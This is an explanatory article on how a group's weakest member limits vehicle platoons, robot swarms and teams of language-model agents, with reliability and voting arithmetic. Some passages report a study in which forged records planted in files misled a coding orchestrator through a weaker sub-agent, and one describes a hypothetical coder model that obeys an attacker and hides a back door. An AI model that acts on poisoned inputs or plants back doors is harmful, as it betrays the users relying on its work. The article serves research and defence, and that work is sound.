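# Weakest-link constraints in mixed-capability groups of cooperating AI agents

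## What it means for the weakest member to limit a group

A group has a weakest-link constraint when its result depends on its worst member, so that improving the others adds little or nothing. The name comes from the chain, which breaks at its weakest link however strong the rest are. Engineers, economists and psychologists have each described such constraints, which now also arise in groups of cooperating vehicles, robots and language models.

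The problem arises in vehicle platoons, which are lines of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control, usually exchanging data by radio. Short gaps reduce air drag and let a road carry more traffic. Mair and Althoff (2023), in *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning*, simulated a platoon of three trucks and two cars. The hardest deceleration each vehicle could reach ranged from 5 m/s² for the worst truck to 10 m/s² for the better car. From 25 m/s, that truck needs about 62 metres to stop and that car about 31. If the truck follows the car closely and the car brakes fully, the two collide. The truck therefore has to leave a longer gap, and better brakes on the car would lengthen it further. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) likewise traces the smallest workable spacing in real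 platoons to differences in braking ability and tyre grip.

A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that coordinate through local sensing and signalling, with no central command. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield sent ten small robots towards an infrared beacon and made one fail on the way. When that robot failed completely, the others drove round it as they would any obstacle, and the last of them got clear after 387 seconds on average. When only its motors failed, it went on signalling, so the others kept turning back towards it to hold the group together, and getting clear took 879 seconds. This partial failure, a fault that leaves an agent taking part in the group while doing some of its job badly, delayed the swarm far more than the loss of the whole robot.

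The third case is a cheap language model that reads files for an expensive one. In coding tools such as Claude Code, an orchestrator (a model that splits up a task) can hand parts of it to sub-agents, which are often cheaper models. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, asked Claude Code 180 questions about a store of files in which they had planted forged records. The stronger model, Opus 5, gave the answer the forgeries supported once when it searched the files itself, and 75 times when it had to rely on reports from the weaker Haiku 4.5.

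### Agents, groups and two kinds of weakness

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it in its own role, such as a truck with its controller, a robot, or a language model working on a task. Wang and Mannby count each running instance of a language model as one agent if it has its own role, so two copies of the same model with separate instructions and memory are two agents. A mixed-capability group is a set of agents that share a task but differ in ability, reliability or alignment. Alignment is the degree to which an agent pursues the group's goal.

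The weakest member of a group can be the least capable or the least aligned. The least capable member tries to do its part but does it worst, while the least aligned member pursues something other than the group's goal and may be very capable. Suppose that one model in a software team writes the code and another tests it. The tester is small and misses bugs, so it is the weakest in ability. The coder is excellent, but it follows an attacker's instructions and hides a back door in the program, so it is the weakest in alignment. A more capable coder would only hide the back door better. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) similarly distinguishes a robot swarm's tolerance of robots that merely fail from its tolerance of robots that fail in a way that thwarts what the swarm is trying to do.

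Even where only ability matters, how the members rank depends on the task. Wang and Mannby compared 18 models on two kinds of deception, a forged document and another agent's bare assertion. Models that gave in to the document more often tended to resist the assertion better (rank correlation −0.76). A builder who used one of these tests to identify the weakest member would often misidentify the weakest member on the other.

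The least capable member does not always do the most harm. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) examined sub-agents that inherit working notes from the model above them, including notes that a later correction has replaced. Sub-agents of middling capability trusted the outdated notes too much. Stronger ones avoided this mistake because they could compare the old note with the corrected one. Without the corrected note, every model tested followed the outdated conclusion, so the stronger models' apparent reliability depended partly on the material they received.

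The arrangement of a group matters as much as the quality of its members, and a very weak member may not constrain the others at all. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) studied swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots with faults in up to 60% of them. In open space, dead motors could cripple a robot with almost no effect on the others. In a space with narrow corridors, robots that broke down outside the corridors even helped, because they reduced traffic inside. Failures did serious damage when too few working robots remained or when other robots depended on a broken one.

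### Four ways in which contributions combine

Whether the weakest member determines a group's result depends first on how the members' contributions combine. Four rules cover most cases.

| Rule | The group's result | Example | What a better strongest member adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The worst member's result | A roped party climbs at the pace of its slowest climber | Nothing |
| Product | The members' chances of success, multiplied together | Each of several workers handles the same article, and any of them can ruin it | A gain, reduced by the failures of all the others |
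| Sum | The members' results, added up | Several people pull a weight | The whole of its improvement |
| Maximum | The best member's result | Several people try to solve a puzzle, and one right answer is enough | The whole of its improvement |

A group has a weakest-link constraint in the strict sense only when its performance equals the minimum of its members' performances. Multiplying the members' chances of success comes close to this. If all the chances are below one, their product is smaller than the smallest of them, so the group does worse than its worst member would alone. Unlike the minimum, the product rises whenever any member improves. Under a sum, a weak member adds little but doesn't reduce what the others contribute.

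When a group's result is the maximum of its members' results, weak members do no harm as long as the group can tell which answer is best, and groups often cannot. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes an experiment on three-man US Air Force crews that Torrance published in 1954. When one member had found the right solution before the discussion, the crew failed to adopt it in a tenth of cases if he was the pilot, who had the highest status, and in a third of cases if he was the gunner, who had the lowest. Psychologists speak of a eureka effect when everyone recognises a correct solution on sight. Without that effect, the maximum describes the group's potential but is a less reliable predictor of its actual performance.

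Many real groups follow a threshold rule that lies between the minimum and the maximum. The swarm of Bjerknes and Winfield needed at least five working robots to move towards the beacon. A swarm of ten therefore had spares, but once only five were working, losing any one of them would stop the swarm's progress. The threshold accounts only for missing robots, though, and not for the harm done by a robot that is present and holding the others back.

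### Where the idea comes from

The product rule is the standard formula of reliability engineering. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces it to the German team that built the V-1 missile during the Second World War. Eric Pieruschka advanced the theory that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. More generally, the reliability of a system is R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, with one factor for each part. Engineers call such a system a series system, and some call the formula Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

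NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook for engineers, distinguishes a series system, which fails when any component fails, from two more tolerant kinds. A parallel system survives the loss of a component, and an "r out of n" system works while at least r of its n components do. The series formula also assumes that components fail independently, but cooperating agents often don't. A robot with dead motors slows working robots, and a model that accepts a forgery as genuine passes the error on to the model it reports to.

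In psychology, the idea goes back to Ivan Steiner, who classified group tasks in 1972. As Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck explain his scheme, a conjunctive task requires every member to succeed, which gives the minimum rule. In a disjunctive task, the group must choose one member's proposal, and its potential is that of its best member. An additive task sums the members' contributions, while a discretionary task lets the group decide how to combine them. A larger group has less potential on a conjunctive task because each new member raises the chance that the group includes someone very weak.

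Steiner also distinguished tasks that a group can divide from tasks that it cannot. If a climbing party divides the work, so that the better climbers go ahead, fix ropes and help the others over the hard passages, it can do better than its weakest member could alone. So the minimum rule holds strictly only when everybody has to do the same thing unaided. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies Steiner's categories to teams of language models. It classes voting, debate and selection by a verifier as disjunctive tasks, pooled coverage as additive, and weakest-link coupling as conjunctive.

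Economists came to the weakest-link rule by studying public goods, which everyone in a community enjoys regardless of who pays for them. Traditional theory took the amount available to be the sum of what individuals provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and the smallest contribution sets the total. Under the best-shot rule, any one person's effort might win a single great prize, and the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer showed that the rule also affects how much people choose to contribute, so the usual shortfall in public goods shrinks under the weakest-link rule and grows under the best-shot rule.

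*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the product rule to production. Its name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer measures a worker's skill as the share of a product's full value expected to remain after that worker has done the task. A worker with a skill of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95 times in a hundred and ruin the product the other five. Output depends on all the workers' shares multiplied together. The model also assumes that adding workers cannot make up for low skill, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

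Under the product rule, a skilled worker is therefore worth most among other skilled workers, because skilled coworkers seldom make mistakes that spoil the work. As a result, competing firms end up with staff of similar skill. This is a reason to avoid mixed groups where the product rule holds, but Kremer also discusses other forms of production in which firms do better by combining workers of unequal skill. Anyone who assembles a group has to establish which rule applies before applying this conclusion.

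Liebig's law of the minimum says that the scarcest resource limits a plant's growth. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) cites the 1840 version of the law as a parallel to the proverb, then tests the proverb on a virtual software team. All members first run on the same language model, and the experimenters then replace one of them with a less capable model. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with human teams, because managers cannot change one person's ability while holding everything else fixed. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the phrase to the several skills that a task demands of a single model, not to the members of a group.

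### Performance and safety

A group's weakest member can limit its performance without limiting its safety, or the reverse. Performance is how well the group does its task, and safety is what Winfield and Nembrini describe as "not doing the wrong thing".

The cheap file reader limits the group's safety. When Wang and Mannby repeated the delegation with no forgery in the store, neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, gave a harmful answer on any of the 180 facts. An owner who tested the group on ordinary questions would conclude that it works and saves money. Under attack, the group sometimes did better than its weakest member. Haiku 4.5 alone accepted the forgers' claim on 136 of the 180 facts, against 75 for the pair. With a different forgery, a false note signed by a senior archivist, the figures were almost equal, at 22 and 20. The minimum rule is a fair first description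 of these results, but it overstates the weakest member's effect in some of them.

A truck with poor brakes can make a platoon less efficient without making it unsafe. Under the protocol of Mair and Althoff, each vehicle checks at every planning step that it could still stop in time if the one ahead braked fully. If it could not, it brakes or falls back, so a platoon with a weak-braking truck takes up more road and uses more fuel. A weak member can also reduce the performance of a group of language models. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) paired strong and weak models on school mathematics, programming and vehicle routing, and identified the weak partner as the bottleneck. It attributes much of the loss to weak models' trouble in following the long, complex reasoning that strong ones pass to them.

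A faulty robot can limit a swarm's performance or create a safety hazard, depending on the fault. In Winfield and Nembrini's failure analysis, a robot with dead motors anchors the swarm and may keep it from reaching its target. A robot whose radio fails wanders off, and the swarm carries on almost as before, but the lost robot is now moving around unsupervised, which is hazardous in some places.

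### Throttling, exclusion and compensation

When the weakest member does set the limit, a group can respond in three ways. One is throttling, in which stronger members deliberately act below their ability to match a weaker one. In Mair and Althoff's platoon, the vehicles negotiate a common braking limit that even the truck with the weakest brakes can meet. The cars give up their harder braking so that all five vehicles can stop at the same rate. They agree on the limit after about five seconds and can then drive much closer together. But a car at the front will need more road to stop than it would if it braked as hard as it could.

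Exclusion means removing a member or giving its output no weight. In the same simulation, the truck with the weakest braking changes lanes after 29 seconds and leaves the platoon. The remaining four vehicles then settle on a common limit that allows harder braking. Losing the truck outweighs this gain if the purpose was to move its cargo.

Compensation means using the group's resources to help, check or repair a weaker member's work, as the climbers do when they fix ropes. Wang and Mannby tried it on the cheap file reader. The forgery got through in 15 of 40 trials, and it got through 3 times when a verifier required the reader to quote the original record. Checking also takes resources, and too much of it defeats the purpose of delegating. An orchestrator that rereads every file itself no longer needs the reader, so it has effectively excluded the reader from the group.

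## Testing whether the weakest member sets the group's result

Throttling, exclusion and compensation all have drawbacks, which are not worth accepting if the weakest member isn't what limits the group. An owner can check whether it is with a swap test, which replaces one member at a time and measures how much the group's result changes. The test has four steps.

1. Score each member alone on the group's own task. If the members do different parts of the work, score each on its own part and give it correct input.
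2. Score the whole group on the same tasks.
3. Compare the group's score with the worst, the mean and the best of the members' scores.
4. Swap one member for a better or worse one, leave everything else as it was, and score the group again. Then put the original member back and go on to the next.

In the comparison from step 3, a group that scores close to its worst member may have a weakest-link constraint. A score below the worst member's suggests that the members' chances of success multiply, and a score above the best member's suggests that they make up for one another's mistakes. But different causes can produce the same score. Suppose three members score 99%, 95% and 80%, and the group scores 80%. The third member may be limiting the group, or the group may be losing good answers when it combines them. If the third member is the limit, replacing it with a better one raises the score,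 while replacing the second member with a better one doesn't. If no replacement changes the score, the limit lies outside the members, perhaps in the instructions or data they all receive.

The swaps measure what reliability engineers call Birnbaum importance. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) defines this as the rate at which the system's chance of working rises with the component's own. For independent components, it equals the system's chance of working when the component is perfect, minus its chance when the component has failed. A tester can therefore estimate it by giving the group correct answers in a member's place, and then wrong ones. If the group succeeds on 94% of tasks in the first case and 54% in the second, the importance is 0.4, and each percentage point the member gains should add 0.4 points to the group's score. The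 wrong answers should resemble the member's real mistakes, because giving no answer can do a different amount of harm from giving a wrong one.

### Swaps in teams of language models

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four to six language-model agents on 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks, with three runs of every line-up. One version of the test removed an agent. Another kept the agent's role and instructions but replaced its model, GPT-5.4, with GPT-OSS-120B. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, removal gave the most importance to roles that a team cannot run without, such as the orchestrator, while replacement spread importance more evenly. Replacing the model is therefore the better way to test whether a member is worth upgrading, because removal mostly shows whether the role is needed.

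The test's conclusion also depends on which model the tester substitutes and what they measure. Larger replacement models did not always give better results, so a tester should score the substitute on its own before relying on it. In a team of medical agents, putting a different model in the specialist's role slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's medical ethics score by 0.06.

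One-at-a-time swaps can miss members that duplicate each other. In a team for office work, two agents had the same role, so removing one of them had almost no effect. The Shapley value accounts for such overlap by averaging a member's contribution over every subset of the group. With five members, this means testing 32 subsets, compared with six line-ups for one-at-a-time swaps. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the method to the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of a single agent. For whole teams, Lu and colleagues found that one-at-a-time swaps usually ranked members similarly to the Shapley value and used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens.

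They also tried a shortcut, asking a model to predict how the team would do without a given member. On the Minecraft benchmark, 30% to 52% of its predictions were wrong, and most errors were predictions of success where the team failed. The swaps therefore have to be run, not predicted. Swaps measure a member's effect over many tasks, so tracing one failed run to one agent takes other methods.

### The arithmetic of a chain

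Suppose three agents form a chain, in which each works on the output of the one before it. They succeed at rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and their failures are independent. The chain succeeds only if all three do, so its success rate is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.752. Raising the last agent's rate from 0.80 to 0.90 brings the chain to 0.846, while making the second agent perfect brings it only to 0.792.

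The derivative of the product explains the difference. If P = p₁p₂p₃, then ∂P/∂p₃ = p₁p₂ = P/p₃. Likewise, the derivative for each stage is P divided by that stage's success rate, so it is largest where the success rate is lowest. Here, a one-point improvement at the third stage adds 0.94 points to the chain's success rate, compared with 0.79 at the second and 0.76 at the first.

Under a true minimum, those three figures would be 1, 0 and 0. In the chain, a point gained at the second stage raises the product 84% as much as a point gained at the third, so improving the second stage is more efficient if a point there takes less than 84% of the resources that a point at the third stage takes. As the third stage improves beyond 0.95, the product keeps rising, but a true minimum would not, because the second stage would then be the weakest.

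The weakest stage's larger advantage is that it has more room to improve. Halving its failure rate raises the chain's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second stage and 0.4 for the first.

### The arithmetic of a vote

When several members answer the same question and the majority decides, a weak member can be useful. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three members are right 90%, 90% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. The two strong members are both right in 81% of cases. They disagree in 18%, and the weak member's vote then decides the answer. The group's success rate is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.60 = 0.918, slightly better than its best member's. The group does better than its best member as long as the weak member is right more than half the time.

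If a second weak member replaces one of the strong members, the rates become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The two weak members are both right in 36% of cases and disagree in 48%, and when they disagree, the strong member decides. The group is therefore right in 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.90 = 79.2% of cases. That is above both the worst member (60%) and the mean (70%), but the owner would do better to use the strong member alone. In 14.4% of cases the weak members overrule the strong member when it is right, and in only 3.6% they correct it when it is wrong. Each weak member would have to be right 75% of the time for the vote to match the strong member's accuracy.

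### Weighting votes by log-odds

Instead of excluding weak members, a group can give their votes less weight. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely beforehand, and that member i is right with probability pᵢ whichever of them is true. If A is true, the probability of the observed votes is a product with a factor pᵢ for each member that chose A and a factor 1 − pᵢ for each that chose B. If B is true, the factors change places. Dividing the first product by the second leaves pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for every vote for A and the inverse for every vote for B. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

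wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

The group should choose the answer with the larger total. The weight is called the log-odds of the member's being right.

A member that is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. In a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the two weak members have a combined weight of 0.81, so they never change the outcome. The best rule is to follow the strong member, which gives 90% accuracy. Six weak members would have to agree to overrule the strong one. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) works through the case of two unequal voters, where the better one also always decides. In a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the strong members cancel out when they disagree and the weak one decides, as in a simple majority.

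Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers, because independent errors scatter across the wrong options. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight log(pᵢm / (1 − pᵢ)), where m is the number of wrong options, assuming that a mistaken member is equally likely to choose any of them. With four options, the strong member's weight becomes 3.30 and each weak member's becomes 1.50, so three weak members that agree can overrule the strong one.

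The derivation assumes that the group knows each member's true success rate. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that a frequentist approach yields no optimal rule when those rates are only estimates. Estimates can still help. Rozza and colleagues inferred the success rates of nine small models from their patterns of agreement, without using any correct answers. The weighted group scored 76.9% on 1,560 questions, two percentage points above its best member.

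### Systems that need k out of n members

Chains and majority votes are both k-out-of-n systems, also called "r out of n" systems. A chain has k = n, a group that needs only one success has k = 1, and a majority of three has k = 2. For unequal members, NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which at least k members work. The table applies this method to the three members of the chain above, again assuming independent failures.

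| Members that must succeed | Group's success rate | Gain from one more point at the 0.99 member | At the 0.95 member | At the 0.80 member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 75.2% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Any two | 98.8% | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Any one | 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

If every member must succeed, improving the weakest member by one point helps the group most. The order reverses if one success is enough, so improving the strongest helps most. This is also true of the 2-out-of-3 system, provided that every member is right more than half the time.

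Even so, perfecting the weakest member of the 2-out-of-3 system would help the group most, adding 1.2 points to its success rate, against 1.0 for the second member and 0.2 for the strongest. Different measures of importance can therefore give opposite rankings. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) compared Birnbaum importance in 2-out-of-3 systems with a measure based on the covariance between component and system, and found that the two tended to rank components in opposite orders. A tester should decide how much each member can feasibly be improved before asking which one matters most.

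### When members make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume independent failures, and language models often fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

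Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and on 5% if the weaker model shared all of the better model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' written answers. At that correlation, both models would be wrong on 2.1% of false claims, about four times the independent figure.

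Shared errors can turn a vote into a strict weakest-link constraint. If the two weak members in the group of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 always give the same answer, they always form the majority. The group is then right 60% of the time, and improving the strong member can't change that. In a chain, however, shared failures help a little. If the weakest stage fails on every task that the other stages would fail, the chain succeeds 80% of the time, which is the weakest stage's own success rate, instead of the 75.2% given by multiplying the stages' rates together.

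In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of k members with an average error correlation φ is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, which is 2.18 for k = 9 and φ = 0.391. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped, because log-odds weights also assume independent errors.

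Average correlation doesn't show how often every member fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that a rule which picks one of the members' answers cannot succeed when all of them are wrong. All 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. A tester should therefore count the tasks that every member fails. The share of tasks left is the highest score such a rule can reach, and a vote may score well below it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, whereas the weights for several options assume that errors are spread among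 the wrong options.

Choosing models from different developers does little to stop them from making the same mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read another way. Replacing a weak model with a stronger one may also help less than expected, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Members can also pass errors to one another if they discuss a question before they vote.

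### A vote among three unequal models

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vote protects a group from a very weak member. Their software looks up the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a chemical substance. One agent finds the agency's page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the images. They replaced the single reader with three, which used GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

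Each model read saved pages for nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 calls. Server errors spoiled three of them. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the listed hazard statements. The vote kept every statement that a majority of the valid answers included. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. These are the results for the seven substances with several statements.

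| Reader | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Vote among the three | 1 of 70 |

The vote corrected almost all of the weakest model's mistakes, but it did no better than the best model alone and needed three calls instead of one. Since GPT-5-mini never failed, the vote was at risk of failing mainly when the other two models failed together. If their failures were independent, that would happen in 0.101 × 0.429 = 4.3% of runs, or about three of the 70, but it never happened. This is weak evidence that the models fail on different pages, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. By chance alone, Gemini's difficult substance would be different from Qwen's three four times in seven. If it had been one of Qwen's, the vote would have failed in about 10% of runs, as often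 as Gemini itself.

The vote's single failure instead began with a server error that removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a statement. Without Gemini, the 2-out-of-3 system had become a 2-out-of-2 system, where either member's mistake is enough to spoil the result. A group that relies on a vote to limit the effect of its weakest member's mistakes needs a rule for missing answers, and the swap test should include runs with a member absent.

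The vote counter can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and the members' votes give a wrong result with probability f, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)f. Adding members cannot bring this below v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated from the models' separate scores that the system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests with an almost perfect counter, compared with 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini, the middle model, alone. A counter that failed 5% of the time would raise the system's failure rate to between 8.3% and 10.8%, largely erasing its advantage over Gemini.

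They also allowed for causes that make all three models fail at once. This changed little because they defined such causes as a share of the best model's failures, and the best model rarely failed. Their calculation treats the two weaker models' other failures as independent, so it leaves out any tendency for those two to fail together, which would do the most damage here.

### Mistakes that give a false verdict

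Too few runs can make a swap look decisive when it isn't. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An unchanged agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the models to their least random mode did not remove the variation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester needs about nine runs of each version to detect a two-point gain reliably, and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

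The number of different tasks also matters. If a tester runs each version of the chain on a separate set of 100 tasks, the difference between 75.2% and 84.6% has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the tester could easily miss even this large gain. With about 280 tasks per version, the tester would detect it four times in five. Using the same tasks for both versions usually reduces the number needed, but a single task can still distort the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300.

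Repeating the same tasks is not a substitute for testing more of them. The 70 runs in the chemical-safety test covered only seven substances. Counted by substance, GPT-5-mini failed on none, Gemini on one and Qwen on three. With so few substances, Tunctürk and colleagues could not tell whether the vote performed differently from the best model.

An unrepresentative mix of tasks can hide the weakest member or make the wrong one look weakest. On pages with a single hazard statement, the three readers were equally good. The same test results imply a failure rate for Qwen of about 34% if such pages make up 20% of requests, as the researchers assumed, but about 9% if they make up 80%. In Rozza and colleagues' pool of models, olmo2-1b was one of the weakest overall but the best at school mathematics problems. An owner who excluded it for its average score would lose the strongest member for that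 kind of work. The test tasks should follow a record of what the group is asked to do, and the tester should report the results for each kind of task separately.

Finally, a tester may rely on capabilities that a developer has declared but nobody has measured. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for a network in which agents register their capabilities, states that a match with a declared capability does not prove that the agent has it. *AgentSearchBench* (2026) compared the descriptions of nearly 10,000 real agents with their performance and found that searches based on descriptions often missed the best-performing agents.

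Asking the agents to predict their own success rates is no safer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Weak members may overestimate themselves most. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested models on command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate on one benchmark by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. Comparing their predictions would therefore understate the gap between the two models by 25 points.

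## Setting gaps and order in a platoon of vehicles with unequal brakes

The gap that a follower needs for an emergency stop depends on its own braking limit and on that of the vehicle ahead. A braking limit is the hardest deceleration that a vehicle can reach, or has agreed not to exceed. Suppose that both vehicles drive at speed v, and that the vehicle ahead has the braking limit b₁ and the follower b₂. The vehicle ahead stops after v²/(2b₁). The follower first travels vτ, where τ is the delay before its brakes take hold, and then needs another v²/(2b₂). The gap has to cover the difference:

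gap = vτ + (v²/2)(1/b₂ − 1/b₁).

*SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking a language model's driving decisions, uses the same comparison of stopping distances to formalise a German traffic rule. The rule requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

The five vehicles that Mair and Althoff simulated had braking limits of 5, 6, 10, 5.5 and 9 m/s². At 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the delay term is 5 metres and v²/2 is 312.5. Behind the 10 m/s² car, the 5 m/s² truck needs a gap of 5 + 312.5 × (1/5 − 1/10) = 36.25 metres. With no delay, it would still need 31.25 metres because its brakes are weaker.

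The delay matters more when the brakes are alike. Massera, Terra and Wolf (2016), in *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic*, calculated that two vehicles with equal brakes could drive 2 metres apart at 25 m/s only if the total delay was at most 80 milliseconds, but brakes alone took up to 100 milliseconds to reach the commanded pressure. *CADET* (2026), a test platform for cooperating vehicles, compared a direct radio warning, which took 20 to 50 milliseconds, with camera images processed in a data centre. In these tests, the follower that received the radio warning never collided and kept a much larger distance than the one that relied on the images.

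The formula fails if the vehicle ahead stops faster than its brakes allow, such as when it hits something. It also assumes the follower's speed is constant during the delay. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a formal safety model for automated driving, instead assumes the follower accelerates as hard as it can until it responds. For a truck that can accelerate at 1 m/s², this adds about a metre to the gap in the example.

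### When the vehicles come closest before they stop

The formula compares the places where the vehicles stop, so it gives the right gap only if they are closest when both have stopped. This happens when both start at the same speed and the follower's brakes are no better than those of the vehicle ahead. The follower is then faster until it stops, so the distance shrinks throughout. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* for identical rail pods that start braking at the same moment. Even if their speeds differ, the distance between two pods either only shrinks or only grows, so checking it at the start and the end is enough.

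A follower with better brakes can come closest during the manoeuvre. It loses distance during the delay and for a while afterwards, until it has slowed to the speed of the vehicle ahead. This happens b₂τ/(b₂ − b₁) seconds after the vehicle ahead begins to brake, and from then on the distance grows. If the vehicle ahead is still moving at that time, the gap has to be at least

b₁b₂τ² / (2(b₂ − b₁)).

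If the vehicle ahead has already stopped by then, the stopping-distance formula applies.

When the 10 m/s² car follows the 9 m/s² car, the stopping-distance formula gives a gap of 1.53 metres, but the follower closes in by 1.80 metres before their speeds become equal after 2 seconds. With a gap of 1.6 metres, the cars would therefore collide before stopping, although a designer who compared only the stopping places would expect them to end up 7 centimetres apart. Massera and colleagues also derive both cases, but their printed formula for the end of the manoeuvre omits the factor of one half, which needs to be restored before the formula is used.

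*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulated sudden braking in a platoon that loses some of its radio messages, and recorded the smallest distance between vehicles in each run. When the front vehicle braked harder, it stopped sooner, but the smallest distance fell. Beyond a certain braking strength, a collision became very likely.

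### Agreeing to brake less hard

If the car's braking is capped at the truck's 5 m/s², the difference term disappears and a gap of 5 metres is enough. But the car's own stopping distance doubles, from 31 to 62.5 metres. The gap shrinks by the same amount, about 31 metres, so the two still add up to 67.5 metres, the distance the truck needs to stop, including the delay.

This moves the risk to the front of the platoon. Suppose an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead and the car brakes at once. With full braking, the car would stop about 9 metres short of the obstacle, but under the agreement it would hit it at 15 m/s. If the car braked fully anyway, the truck 5 metres behind would run into it after 1.2 seconds, travelling about 7 m/s faster than the car.

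In return, the shorter gap saves the truck fuel by reducing air drag. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) models the drag reduction at gap s as α·exp(−s/s₀), where α is roughly 25% to 35% and s₀ is 8 to 15 metres for following trucks. With α at 30% and s₀ at 12 metres, drag falls by about 20% at a gap of 5 metres but only 1.5% at 36 metres, so the truck saves almost no fuel by joining the platoon at the gap its own brakes require.

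### Ordering the vehicles by their brakes

The order of the vehicles changes the gaps because each follower's gap depends on how its brakes compare with those of the vehicle directly ahead. The table applies the two gap formulas to the five vehicles at 25 m/s, again with a delay of 0.2 seconds for each follower. The stopping distances exclude the front vehicle's reaction time.

| Braking limits from front to back (m/s²) | Front vehicle's stopping distance | Four gaps added together |
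|---|---|---|
| Weakest last: 10, 9, 6, 5.5, 5 | 31.3 m | 51.3 m |
| Weakest first: 5, 5.5, 6, 9, 10 | 62.5 m | 4.6 m |
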